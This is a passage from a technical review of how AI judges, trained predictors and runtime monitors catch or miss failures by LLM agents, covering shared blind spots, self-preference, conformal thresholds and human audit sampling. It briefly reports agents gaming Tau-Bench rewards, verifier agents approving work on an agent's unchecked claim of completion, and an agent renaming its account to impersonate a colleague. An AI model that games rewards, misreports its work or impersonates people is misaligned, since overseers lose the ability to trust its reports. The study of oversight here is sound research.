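Random choice is a weak baseline, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the trend with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer appear to make the same mistake, and this happens most often with accurate models.

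To see how this affects judging, Kim and colleagues graded each model's answers using another model's answers as the key. The "judges" overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This result follows almost automatically from the design because such a judge can't accept an answer it didn't give, whereas a real judge can sometimes recognize a good answer it wouldn't have found.

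Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested real verdicts. Nine judges read free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions and decided, without an answer key, whether each was correct. The researchers measured the similarity of each judge and model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Their measure starts from the agreement one would expect by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the expected agreement, the similarity is

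$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. The full version, CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). The judge seems to have been lenient towards both models, but more lenient towards its relative.

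### How many judges a panel is worth

If judges have different blind spots, a panel of several should catch failures that one judge misses. How much a panel adds depends on how correlated its members' errors are. Averaging $k$ independent judges with the same error variance $\sigma^2$ reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/k$. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $r$, the variance is instead $\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)r]/k$. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore

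$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

This number can't exceed $1/r$ however many judges join the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses. The main panel of ten judges consisted of five open-weight models, each used with two prompts.

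| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven developers | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.50 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |

For Kohli's panel, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. For the ten open-weight judges, it gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.50.

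In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. A majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

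The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate they are. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models and smaller open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07, partly because the smaller models made many more errors. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

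Different kinds of model can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Decider, with three ordinary language-model judges on 5,003 human-labelled judgments of essays, chat replies and other texts. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no reasoning. Where Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

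Some of this agreement probably comes from a difference in standards between the models and people. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than the human raters. Models that are all slightly stricter than people will appear to make the same errors, even if they miss nothing.

### From common mistakes to missed failures

The argument that judges will miss an agent's failures depends on three claims:

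1. Language models make many of the same mistakes.
2. A model tends to accept a mistake that it would have made itself.
3. Both of these are true of long agent runs as well as single answers.

If all three are true, a judge that resembles the agent will pass more of its failures than an equally accurate judge that doesn't.

There is good evidence that different models make the same mistakes when they answer questions or rate texts. It is less clear whether they also accept those mistakes when checking another model's work, because checking work can be easier than doing it. For example, a judge that couldn't have written a program may still notice that it crashes.

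In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They had 21 models judge their own answers, those of related models, and those of models from other families. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers that it or a related model had written. Better solvers were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. General leniency can't easily explain this, because the same judges' strictness depended on who had written the answer.

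Lu and colleagues measured a judge's benefit as the share of its approvals that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example of 100 tasks, this is 14 percentage points for the judge with independent errors and 6 for the other. Among recent reasoning models, the benefit was close to zero when a model judged itself, larger when it judged a related model, and largest when it judged a model from another family. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem, so the errors that remain are ones the same model has already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's.

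Question difficulty may still explain part of the gap. A strong model fails mostly on hard questions, while other models also fail on many easy ones, where wrong answers are easier to reject. Comparing judges on the same wrong answers would remove this problem.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that comparison. In the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running the code, and returned a final program.

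| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's failures than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was the better programmer, with 91.4% of its drafts correct compared with 71.6%. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's ten failures than Claude did, and it broke many more working solutions. This suggests that a reviewer's skill matters more than its independence, although ten failures are too few to rule out a modest benefit from using a different model. The reviewers also rewrote programs instead of giving verdicts, so they may have fixed some by solving the problem again without noticing the original bug.

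There is less evidence on agent runs, and it is more mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of research and coding work. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding. In coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, treating optional conditions as requirements.

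A small overlap can still be larger than chance. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all errors that either makes, independent judges with an error rate of 20% would overlap by 11%. Independent judges would overlap by 20.6% only if they were wrong about a third of the time. Even so, the figures are much lower than the overlap of about 40% implied by the accuracy and correlation of the three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. Judges of agents' work may therefore share fewer errors than judges of short responses, perhaps because detailed rubrics and long records allow more varied mistakes.

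Agents often miss errors when they check their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When an agent's own checks showed an error, the error was real 92.65% of the time. When they showed no error, the work was correct only 51.52% of the time. The agents nearly always ran some kind of check, so the problem was what the checks missed. These results don't show whether another model would have caught more. To find out, researchers could have several models attempt the same long tasks and judge one another's runs, then compare how many failures are caught by judges that accept successful runs equally often.

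### Why both miss the same failure

The most familiar explanation for shared blind spots is shared training, since models learn from much of the same public text and can pick up the same misconceptions. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or architecture agreed more on wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

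Training doesn't yet explain why the most capable models resemble each other so much. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. They suspected that preference training, which teaches a model to produce the responses that raters prefer, was the cause. But when they applied a version of it to three small models, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

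#### Self-preference

A judge may also favour work by its own model family. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that early studies often failed to separate this self-preference from quality, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. Researchers can separate the two by comparing how different judges score the same work.

Three comparisons of this kind found self-preference. *GAUGE* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude-based customer-service agents by 0.75 points on a 7-point scale, after accounting for how it and GPT-5.5 rated other agents. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges of complaint handling favoured agents from their own family most, though GPT-5's preference was the weakest. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same tendency for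 medical answers. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have been responding mostly to the answers themselves. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong preference for a judge's own family.

Self-preference raises a judge's scores for models in its own family, which is a different problem from overlooking an error. If the judge adds the same bonus to that family's successful and failed runs, more failures will pass a fixed threshold, but the judge will rank those runs as accurately as before. A higher threshold for that family would correct for the bonus, but it wouldn't help if the judge and the agent both misunderstand how a library works.

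#### The same misleading record

A judge that relies on the agent's account of its work can repeat the agent's mistake even if the two models have nothing in common. In *TeamBench* (2026), one agent does the work and a verifier agent decides whether to accept it. In the 384 wrongly accepted submissions analyzed, some verifiers repeated the first agent's claim of completion without checking it against the requirements, and others approved the work without looking at the evidence. The first pattern was most common with Gemini 3 Flash and the second with Claude Haiku 4.5.

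A record can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. An agent that misunderstands a task may write a test for the wrong behaviour, run it, and correctly report that it passed. Any judge that treats the test as proof will then accept the wrong behaviour as correct. A clean check had little value in the Terminal-Bench results, which shows how often this kind of evidence is wrong.

#### Missing or unused evidence

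Sometimes neither the agent nor the judge has the information needed to notice a failure, such as the exact name of a setting that appears only in outside documentation. But the information is often available. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

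In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for him in the company chat. It then sent its question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The record contained evidence of both mistakes, so a judge wouldn't have needed new information to catch them.

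The 72% probably overestimates what a judge could catch during a run. Claude made the annotations after reading each complete trajectory, and a contradiction is easier to find when you already know the run failed. Claude could also have its own blind spots. Wang and colleagues compared its annotations with human labels of the decisive mistake, but that comparison tests whether Claude found where the error began, not whether the evidence against it was clear at the time.

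### Blind spots that come from the labels

A trained predictor can avoid some of a model judge's weaknesses because it learns from outcomes instead of relying on what looks correct. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), an untrained Qwen3 language model judged nearly every run successful, so it recognized almost none of the failures in a test set of more than 43,000 coding runs. After training, it recognized 64% of the failures and 85% of the successes.

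The trained model still missed more than a third of the failures. Prompted judges may miss the same subtle failures, but the reported scores don't show whether they do. The much simpler classifiers that use error counts or word frequencies don't evaluate whether a patch is correct, so they are unlikely to make the same mistakes about it as the agent. But they also detect little about how a particular run is going.

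Every trained predictor is also limited to learning from failures that the labels record. Suppose 40 of 100 coding runs fail the tests, and another 10 pass even though the patch is wrong. A predictor that perfectly reproduced the test results would catch only 40 of the 50 failures and rate the other 10 as low risk, but it would appear to catch every failure. Testing it on more runs labeled the same way would never reveal the missed failures.

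Li cites three studies that found test results on SWE-bench to be unreliable labels, and another that found agents can earn rewards on Tau-Bench without doing the task properly. The official Tau-Bench scores ignore the rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. A predictor trained on those scores would learn to treat violations as harmless, while a prompted judge that has read the policy can detect them.

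Labels can also be wrong by marking acceptable work as a failure. If a task description leaves out something that the tests require, reasonable solutions fail. A predictor learns to forecast those failures, which is correct for the benchmark but misleads a user who might have accepted the work.

A predictor trained on some wrong labels can still make correct forecasts. If the ten bad patches that pass the tests come from runs that resemble other failed runs, perhaps because the agent kept rewriting the same function, the predictor may flag them anyway. An evaluation based on the tests would then count these correct warnings as false alarms. The predictor is most likely to miss failures when the tests consistently miss one kind, such as security holes, because it then has no examples of that kind labelled as failures.

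### Reducing shared misses

#### A judge from another developer

The easiest remedy is to use another developer's model as the checker, which should reduce self-preference. It is less certain to reduce shared blind spots, because leading models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this remedy on 30 pieces of code and text into which Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

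However, the mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Of the 150 errors, 65 were missed by both Claude and GPT-5.4, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

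The experiment is weak evidence for other reasons too. Most of the Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, but the scoring program looked for matching keywords in Korean, which could have lowered Claude's score. Song also couldn't check the Claude records against the model's original output.

Together with the results of Xiang and colleagues, this suggests choosing the most capable judge available and, when two are about equally good, using the one from a different developer than the agent's. A weaker judge chosen only for its independence may add more errors than it removes. In Song's experiment, the cheapest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

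#### Tests and different information

Running the agent's output provides evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. Error signals were highly reliable on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that a failed check deserves attention even when the agent and the judge are both confident. A passed check is much weaker evidence if the agent wrote the check itself. Tests are less likely to repeat the agent's misunderstanding if they are written from the original request by someone who hasn't seen the agent's solution.

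When a task has no tests, a judge can look at evidence the agent didn't use. For example, it could search the company directory for Alex Turner instead of judging whether the agent's messages seem reasonable. Wang and colleagues concluded that such judges, together with requirements fixed at the start and checks against the actual environment, could have caught most of the errors in their 95 runs. This is the annotator's assessment, since nobody added these measures and repeated the runs.

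Giving a judge less information seems to have little effect on how well it reviews work. Song's experiment scored Claude on a measure that balances errors found against false alarms. Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed work in a fresh session, without the request or the earlier conversation, and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hiding the original request from GPT-5.4 changed its score by only 0.2 points.

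#### Human review of approved runs

Human reviewers can find failures that the agent, the judge and the tests all miss. To measure how many there are, they have to examine a random sample of the runs that the judge approved, because every failure it missed is among those runs. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing a verifier on the agent's actual errors instead of planted ones.

A reviewer can detect a serious problem from a small sample but can't measure it well. In the example of 100 tasks, a reviewer who checked 20 random approvals would find at least one failed run 97% of the time if the judge's errors were correlated with the agent's, and 76% of the time if they were independent. To reliably distinguish a 14% failure rate among approvals from a 6% rate, the reviewer would need to check about 90 approvals from a larger batch of runs.

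## Selective prediction: forecasting only when confident

In selective prediction, a predictor gives a forecast only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. EarlyEval abstains and lets a run continue when neither of its two probabilities is high enough, and Gill and colleagues gave the mid-run version of Precog-RM the same option. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for a classifier that can decline to answer for a penalty.

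A selective predictor's coverage is the share of runs for which it makes a forecast, and its selective risk is the share of those forecasts that are wrong.

### A risk–coverage curve from ten runs

Suppose a predictor forecasts failure whenever it estimates a chance of failure above 50%. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the outcome it forecasts, so if it estimates a 4% chance of failure, it forecasts success with 96% confidence. The table lists ten invented runs from highest to lowest confidence. Each row gives the coverage and risk when the threshold is set to include that run and every run above it.

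| Chance of failure | Forecast | Outcome | Confidence | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Failure | Failure | 0.97 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.04 | Success | Success | 0.96 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Failure | Failure | 0.93 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.10 | Success | Failure | 0.90 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.88 | Failure | Failure | 0.88 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.83 | Failure | Failure | 0.83 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.22 | Success | Success | 0.78 | 70% | 14% |
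| 0.70 | Failure | Success | 0.70 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.38 | Success | Failure | 0.62 | 90% | 33% |
| 0.55 | Failure | Success | 0.55 | 100% | 40% |

At 100% coverage, meaning a forecast for every run, 40% of the forecasts are wrong. Dropping the three least confident forecasts cuts the error rate to 14%. At 40% coverage the error rate rises to 25%, because the stricter threshold removes three more forecasts, all correct, and keeps one that is confident but wrong.

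Papers often summarize the curve by its area, called AURC, which is roughly the average of the last column (0.174 here); lower is better. *READY or Not* (2026) uses AURC to measure how well a system decides which of a company agent's results to accept and which to pass to a person.

AURC depends heavily on the base rate. If four of ten forecasts are wrong, the AURC is 0.113 even when those four have the lowest confidence, which is the best possible ordering. For an agent that fails only 10% of its runs, a predictor can get a lower AURC without any information about the runs. If it always forecasts success and assigns confidence at random, its expected risk is 10% at every coverage, so its AURC averages 0.10.

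A related measure, AUARC, averages the success rate among the remaining runs as the riskiest ones are dropped. Tayebati and colleagues report that TRACER, their score based on the worst steps of a run, improves AUARC by up to 55% over other uncertainty measures. The maximum AUARC is 1, so if the 55% is a relative gain, the weaker measure must have scored below about 0.65. A random score gets an AUARC equal to the agent's success rate, so for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the largest possible relative gain over random is 25%.

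Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, so neither measures whether 95% of forecasts made with a confidence of 0.95 are right.

### Setting the threshold

The usual first step is to correct the probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the predictor's raw score $z$ by a constant $T$, which the developer fits on runs that weren't used for training:

$$p = \sigma(z/T).$$

Dividing a raw score of 3 by $T = 2$ lowers the probability from 95% to 82%. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the risk–coverage curve stays the same and only the confidence at each point on it changes.

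The developer then tries thresholds on a validation set and picks one with an acceptable error rate. Small validation sets make this risky. If a threshold accepts 20 validation runs and all 20 forecasts are right, the true error rate could easily be 10%, because a predictor with that error rate would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 accepted runs without an error. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes the estimated error rate even more optimistic.

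*Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses this kind of calculation in a system that ends runs early when it predicts they will fail. At each checkpoint, the system sets a threshold that, with 95% confidence, lets at least a chosen share of would-be successful runs continue. If the calibration data contain too few successful runs for that confidence level, the system stops no runs at that checkpoint. A less cautious version saves more computation, but when the calibration set is small it can stop more would-be successful runs than intended.

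Conformal risk control takes a different route to a guarantee. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone. Their concern is harmful actions, such as sending money to the wrong person, rather than failed tasks, but the method is the same. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the system carries out the action only if the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. For each of $n$ labelled calibration actions, let $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if the action is harmful and the system would have carried it out. The method picks the highest threshold for which

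$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 counts the next, unseen action as an error. With 99 calibration actions and a limit $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four harmful actions. With fewer than 19 calibration actions, no threshold can meet the 5% limit.

The formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, not as a share of the executed ones. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the system executes 200, a 5% limit allows 50 harmful actions, a quarter of those executed. Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as limiting the harmful share of autonomous actions, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. To limit the error rate among accepted cases, a developer can apply the binomial calculation above to the accepted calibration cases and correct for the number of thresholds tried.

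CORA's results are mixed. On 150 harmful phone tasks, its harm rate was 4.37%, while AutoGLM, the agent it was built around, had a rate of 3.58% on its own. CORA's formal guarantee didn't cover these tasks because they came from outside the calibration data. CORA was much better than AutoGLM at choosing the right response to each task (79.8% against 44.4%). On the MobileRisk benchmark, it flagged 76.5% of the unsafe cases but also 53.9% of the safe ones.

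### What the guarantee covers

Conformal guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The error rate then stays within the limit on average, but the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular run or kind of task. For example, an average error rate of 5% could mean no errors on the easiest 80% of tasks and a 25% error rate on the rest.

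A low error rate does not imply high coverage, the share of cases on which the predictor makes a forecast, because a predictor that always abstains makes no errors. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that, for structured outputs such as extracted data fields, any procedure must sometimes abstain on a minimum share of cases to meet an error target.

Related tasks can violate the assumption of independence even when nothing has changed. Ten tasks from one code repository contain less information than ten unrelated tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when they grouped the tasks by repository.

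#### A new agent

A change of agent is probably the most common problem in practice. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) measured its effect using 4,989 runs by ten language models on SWE-bench Verified. The predictor had EarlyEval's design, without the features based on the reference solution. For each model, Cao trained the predictor on runs by the other nine and let it forecast once its calibrated confidence reached 95%.

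| Forecast | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,465 | 94.6% |
| Failure | 357 | 85.4% |
| None | 2,167 | – |

The predictor made a forecast in 57% of cases (coverage), and 6.5% of those forecasts were wrong (selective risk). That error rate is slightly higher than the threshold was set to allow, and the rate for forecasts of failure was much higher. Of the 52 wrong forecasts of failure, 25 concerned Gemini 3 Pro, which had no recorded failures on these tasks, probably because of a fault in the data. Without those 25, forecasts of failure were right 91.9% of the time.

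One large error, for GPT-5 mini, is also not visible in the averages. When the predictor forecast that this agent would succeed, it was right only 78.3% of the time, although its average confidence was about 97%. GPT-5 mini's lower success rate explains only part of this gap, since correcting for it left the confidence 14 points too high. Cao then trained predictors on eight models at a time and applied each to the two left out. Calibration usually differed little between the training models and the held-out models, with a median difference of about 2 points for forecasts of success and 4 for forecasts of failure. So a threshold usually transfers to a new agent reasonably well but occasionally fails badly, and finding out which has happened requires labelling some of the new agent's runs.

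#### New kinds of task

All ten models attempted the same 500 tasks, so Cao's main results don't show how the predictor performs on new tasks. When Cao trained and tested the same design on Terminal-Bench, the predictor made forecasts for only 24% of runs at the 95% threshold.

If only the mix of tasks changes, a developer can reweight the calibration data. Feng and colleagues weight each phone app by its share of actual use divided by its share of the calibration set. An app that accounts for 30% of use but only 10% of the calibration data gets a weight of 3. Reweighting can't help with an app missing from the calibration data, or with a new kind of failure in a familiar app.

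#### Selection by the predictor

When a predictor stops a run, nobody learns whether that run would have succeeded, so the next calibration set contains only runs that the predictor did not stop. If the predictor wrongly stops every run that uses an unusual but effective method, the mistake will not show up in later data.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) handles both this problem and changes to the model. Its algorithm releases an answer only at a threshold it has certified, and it keeps testing thresholds as the model learns. But it checks every answer for correctness, including the ones it withholds, which is feasible during training with an automatic checker and rarely feasible for a deployed agent.

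### Thirty checks, thirty chances of a false alarm

A threshold calibrated for one forecast per run is too loose for a monitor that checks after every step. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a successful run. Over 30 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Real checks overlap because each one covers all the steps covered by the one before, so the chance is usually lower than 79%, but it can still be several times 5%.

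*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) limits false alarms by calibrating on whole runs. It records the highest warning score that each successful calibration run reached at any step, then sets the threshold so that few of these maximum scores exceed it. The resulting limit applies to the entire run, regardless of its length or how strongly the checks are correlated. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful calibration runs. With fewer, the monitor never raises an alarm.

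Their warning score also accumulates evidence over the run. A small classifier reads all the scores that a judge has given so far, $S_{1:t}$, and estimates the chance of failure. E-valuator converts this into

$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid S_{1:t})}{P(\text{success} \mid S_{1:t})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{fail})}.$$

If the classifier estimates an 80% chance of failure for an agent that normally succeeds 60% of the time, $M_t$ is 4 × 1.5, or 6. The judge's scores are then six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. If these ratios were exact, $M_t$ would have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 in a successful run, no matter how many checks the monitor made. Estimated ratios don't guarantee this, so Sadhuka and colleagues still calibrate the threshold on the maximum scores.

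They tested the method on HotpotQA, where Claude Haiku 3.5 judged an agent's progress after each tool call. These are the results with the limit on false alarms set at 40%:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability, unadjusted | 60% | 84% |
| Evidence ratio with the theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Judge's probability, calibrated on maximum scores | 12% | 36% |
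| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught nearly as many failures as the unadjusted judge, with about half the false alarms. But few people would accept a monitor that interrupts 31% of successful runs, and a stricter limit on false alarms would mean catching fewer failures. The limit caps only the share of successful runs that are interrupted, so many alarms can still be false when failures are rare.

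The savings from stopping flagged runs were modest on MATH, a set of competition math problems. E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, while skipping a random 16% of the problems would have kept 84%. On its best dataset, it kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### Do probabilities mean the same thing throughout a run?

Using one threshold at every step assumes that a 90% chance of success means the same at step 5 as at step 25. The trajectory proper score of Raghu and colleagues tests the whole sequence of forecasts. If $F_t$ is the forecast chance of success at step $t$ and $Y$ is the outcome, the score is

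$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y), \qquad w_t = \frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}.$$

Here $S$ is any strictly proper score for which higher is better, such as $-(F_t - Y)^2$. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for early steps, where a bad forecast can affect more of the run. In a three-step run, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

Suppose such a run fails after one forecaster gave it a 90%, 90% and 10% chance of success, and another gave it 50%, 30% and 10%. A score based on the last forecast rates them equally, while TPS gives them −0.68 and −0.16. Because $S$ is strictly proper, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance of success at every step. Scoring the average or the lowest forecast of each run lacks this property, and can make an honest sequence score worse than a dishonest one.

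The proof requires weights that are fixed in advance, but the weights above depend on the run's final length. This matters when length is related to the outcome, as in the SWE-agent data, where failed runs last longer. Suppose successful runs take 9 steps and failed ones 39. The first forecast then gets a weight of 0.20 in a successful run and 0.05 in a failed one. If the true chance of success is 50%, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 80%. Raghu and colleagues limit the theorem to runs of a fixed length, but they score runs of different lengths in their experiments. Giving step $t$ the same weight in every run would avoid the problem.

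Counting unfinished runs can also change the score, even if the forecasts stay the same. In WebShop, Raghu and colleagues first scored only the completed runs and got −0.816 nats. When they added the runs that hit the step limit and counted them as failures, the score rose to −0.657. The recalibrated forecasts were mostly low, so they scored better once more runs counted as failures. This shortcut, like the exact version of the method, assumes that the cutoff was unrelated to how the run was going, so it can't be used to score runs that a monitor stopped because they looked likely to fail.

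### Confident forecasts on unfamiliar failures

A customer-service agent might be connected to an outdated copy of the order database. Every tool call works, the agent never repeats itself, and customers thank it for the refund, but the real orders don't change. A predictor trained on runs that failed through errors, loops and complaints would probably forecast success with high confidence, because its confidence reflects how clearly a run resembles past successes rather than past failures.

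Abstention doesn't help, because the predictor still assigns high confidence to the runs that fail. Suppose it normally accepts 500 of 1,000 runs as likely successes and is wrong about 20 of them, a risk of 4%. If the database fault then makes another 20 of the accepted runs fail, the risk doubles to 8%, but coverage and average confidence stay the same. A stricter threshold could raise the risk further, to 10%, if it halved the number of accepted runs and removed 15 of the 20 ordinary errors but none of the new ones.

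Confident mistakes about failed runs are common even without a new kind of fault. In Cao's data, the predictor made forecasts for 437 failed runs and wrongly forecast success for 132 of them (30%). The selective risk was still only 6.5% because most of the forecasts were for runs that succeeded. Cao didn't sort the failures by type, so some of the 132 may have been familiar ones that the predictor missed.

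A separate test for unfamiliar inputs could make the predictor abstain when a run contains a new tool or error message, but the database fault produces neither. A second model that reads the same trajectory could easily miss the fault too. Checking a few of the confidently approved refunds against the live order database would expose it.

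## Acting on a forecast: review, stop, retry or intervene

Deciding what to do about a run that will probably fail can require more information than the forecast itself. Someone choosing which finished runs to read only needs to know where failures are likely, whether they come from hard tasks or bad runs. Someone deciding whether to restart an agent needs to know whether a new attempt would go better, and someone deciding whether to interrupt it needs to know how it will react.

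### Choosing what people review

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 20, and a reviewer has time to read 30. Thirty tasks chosen at random contain 6 failures on average. If a predictor flags 30 tasks that include 14 of the failures, a reviewer who recognizes every failure finds those 14 and leaves 6 among the 70 unread tasks. The failure rate among unread tasks is then 8.6%, compared with an average of 20% under random selection.

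A predictor could achieve this without using any information from the runs. Differences between tasks inflate pooled AUROC, but they are useful to this reviewer, who only has to decide which tasks to open.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that human review capacity doesn't automatically grow when agents produce more patches. It also describes research on overreliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output. Participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A flag that identifies the suspicious file or the missing confirmation may therefore help a reviewer more than a probability alone. However, researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions also apply to reviewing an agent's completed actions.

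### The auditor's formula

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because they can't check every transaction either. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, defines audit risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material error. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) breaks this risk into three parts, and AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* multiplies them:

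$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}.$$

Each part has a rough equivalent for agents:

| Part | For a company's accounts | For an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | An error occurs, before considering any controls | The run fails |
| Control risk | The company's own controls miss the error | The judge or the tests pass the failed run |
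| Detection risk | The auditor's procedures miss the error | Human review misses a failure that the judge passed |

The product is the share of all tasks that end as unnoticed failures if each factor is a probability conditional on the ones before it. *AS 1101* says only that audit risk is "a function of" its parts.

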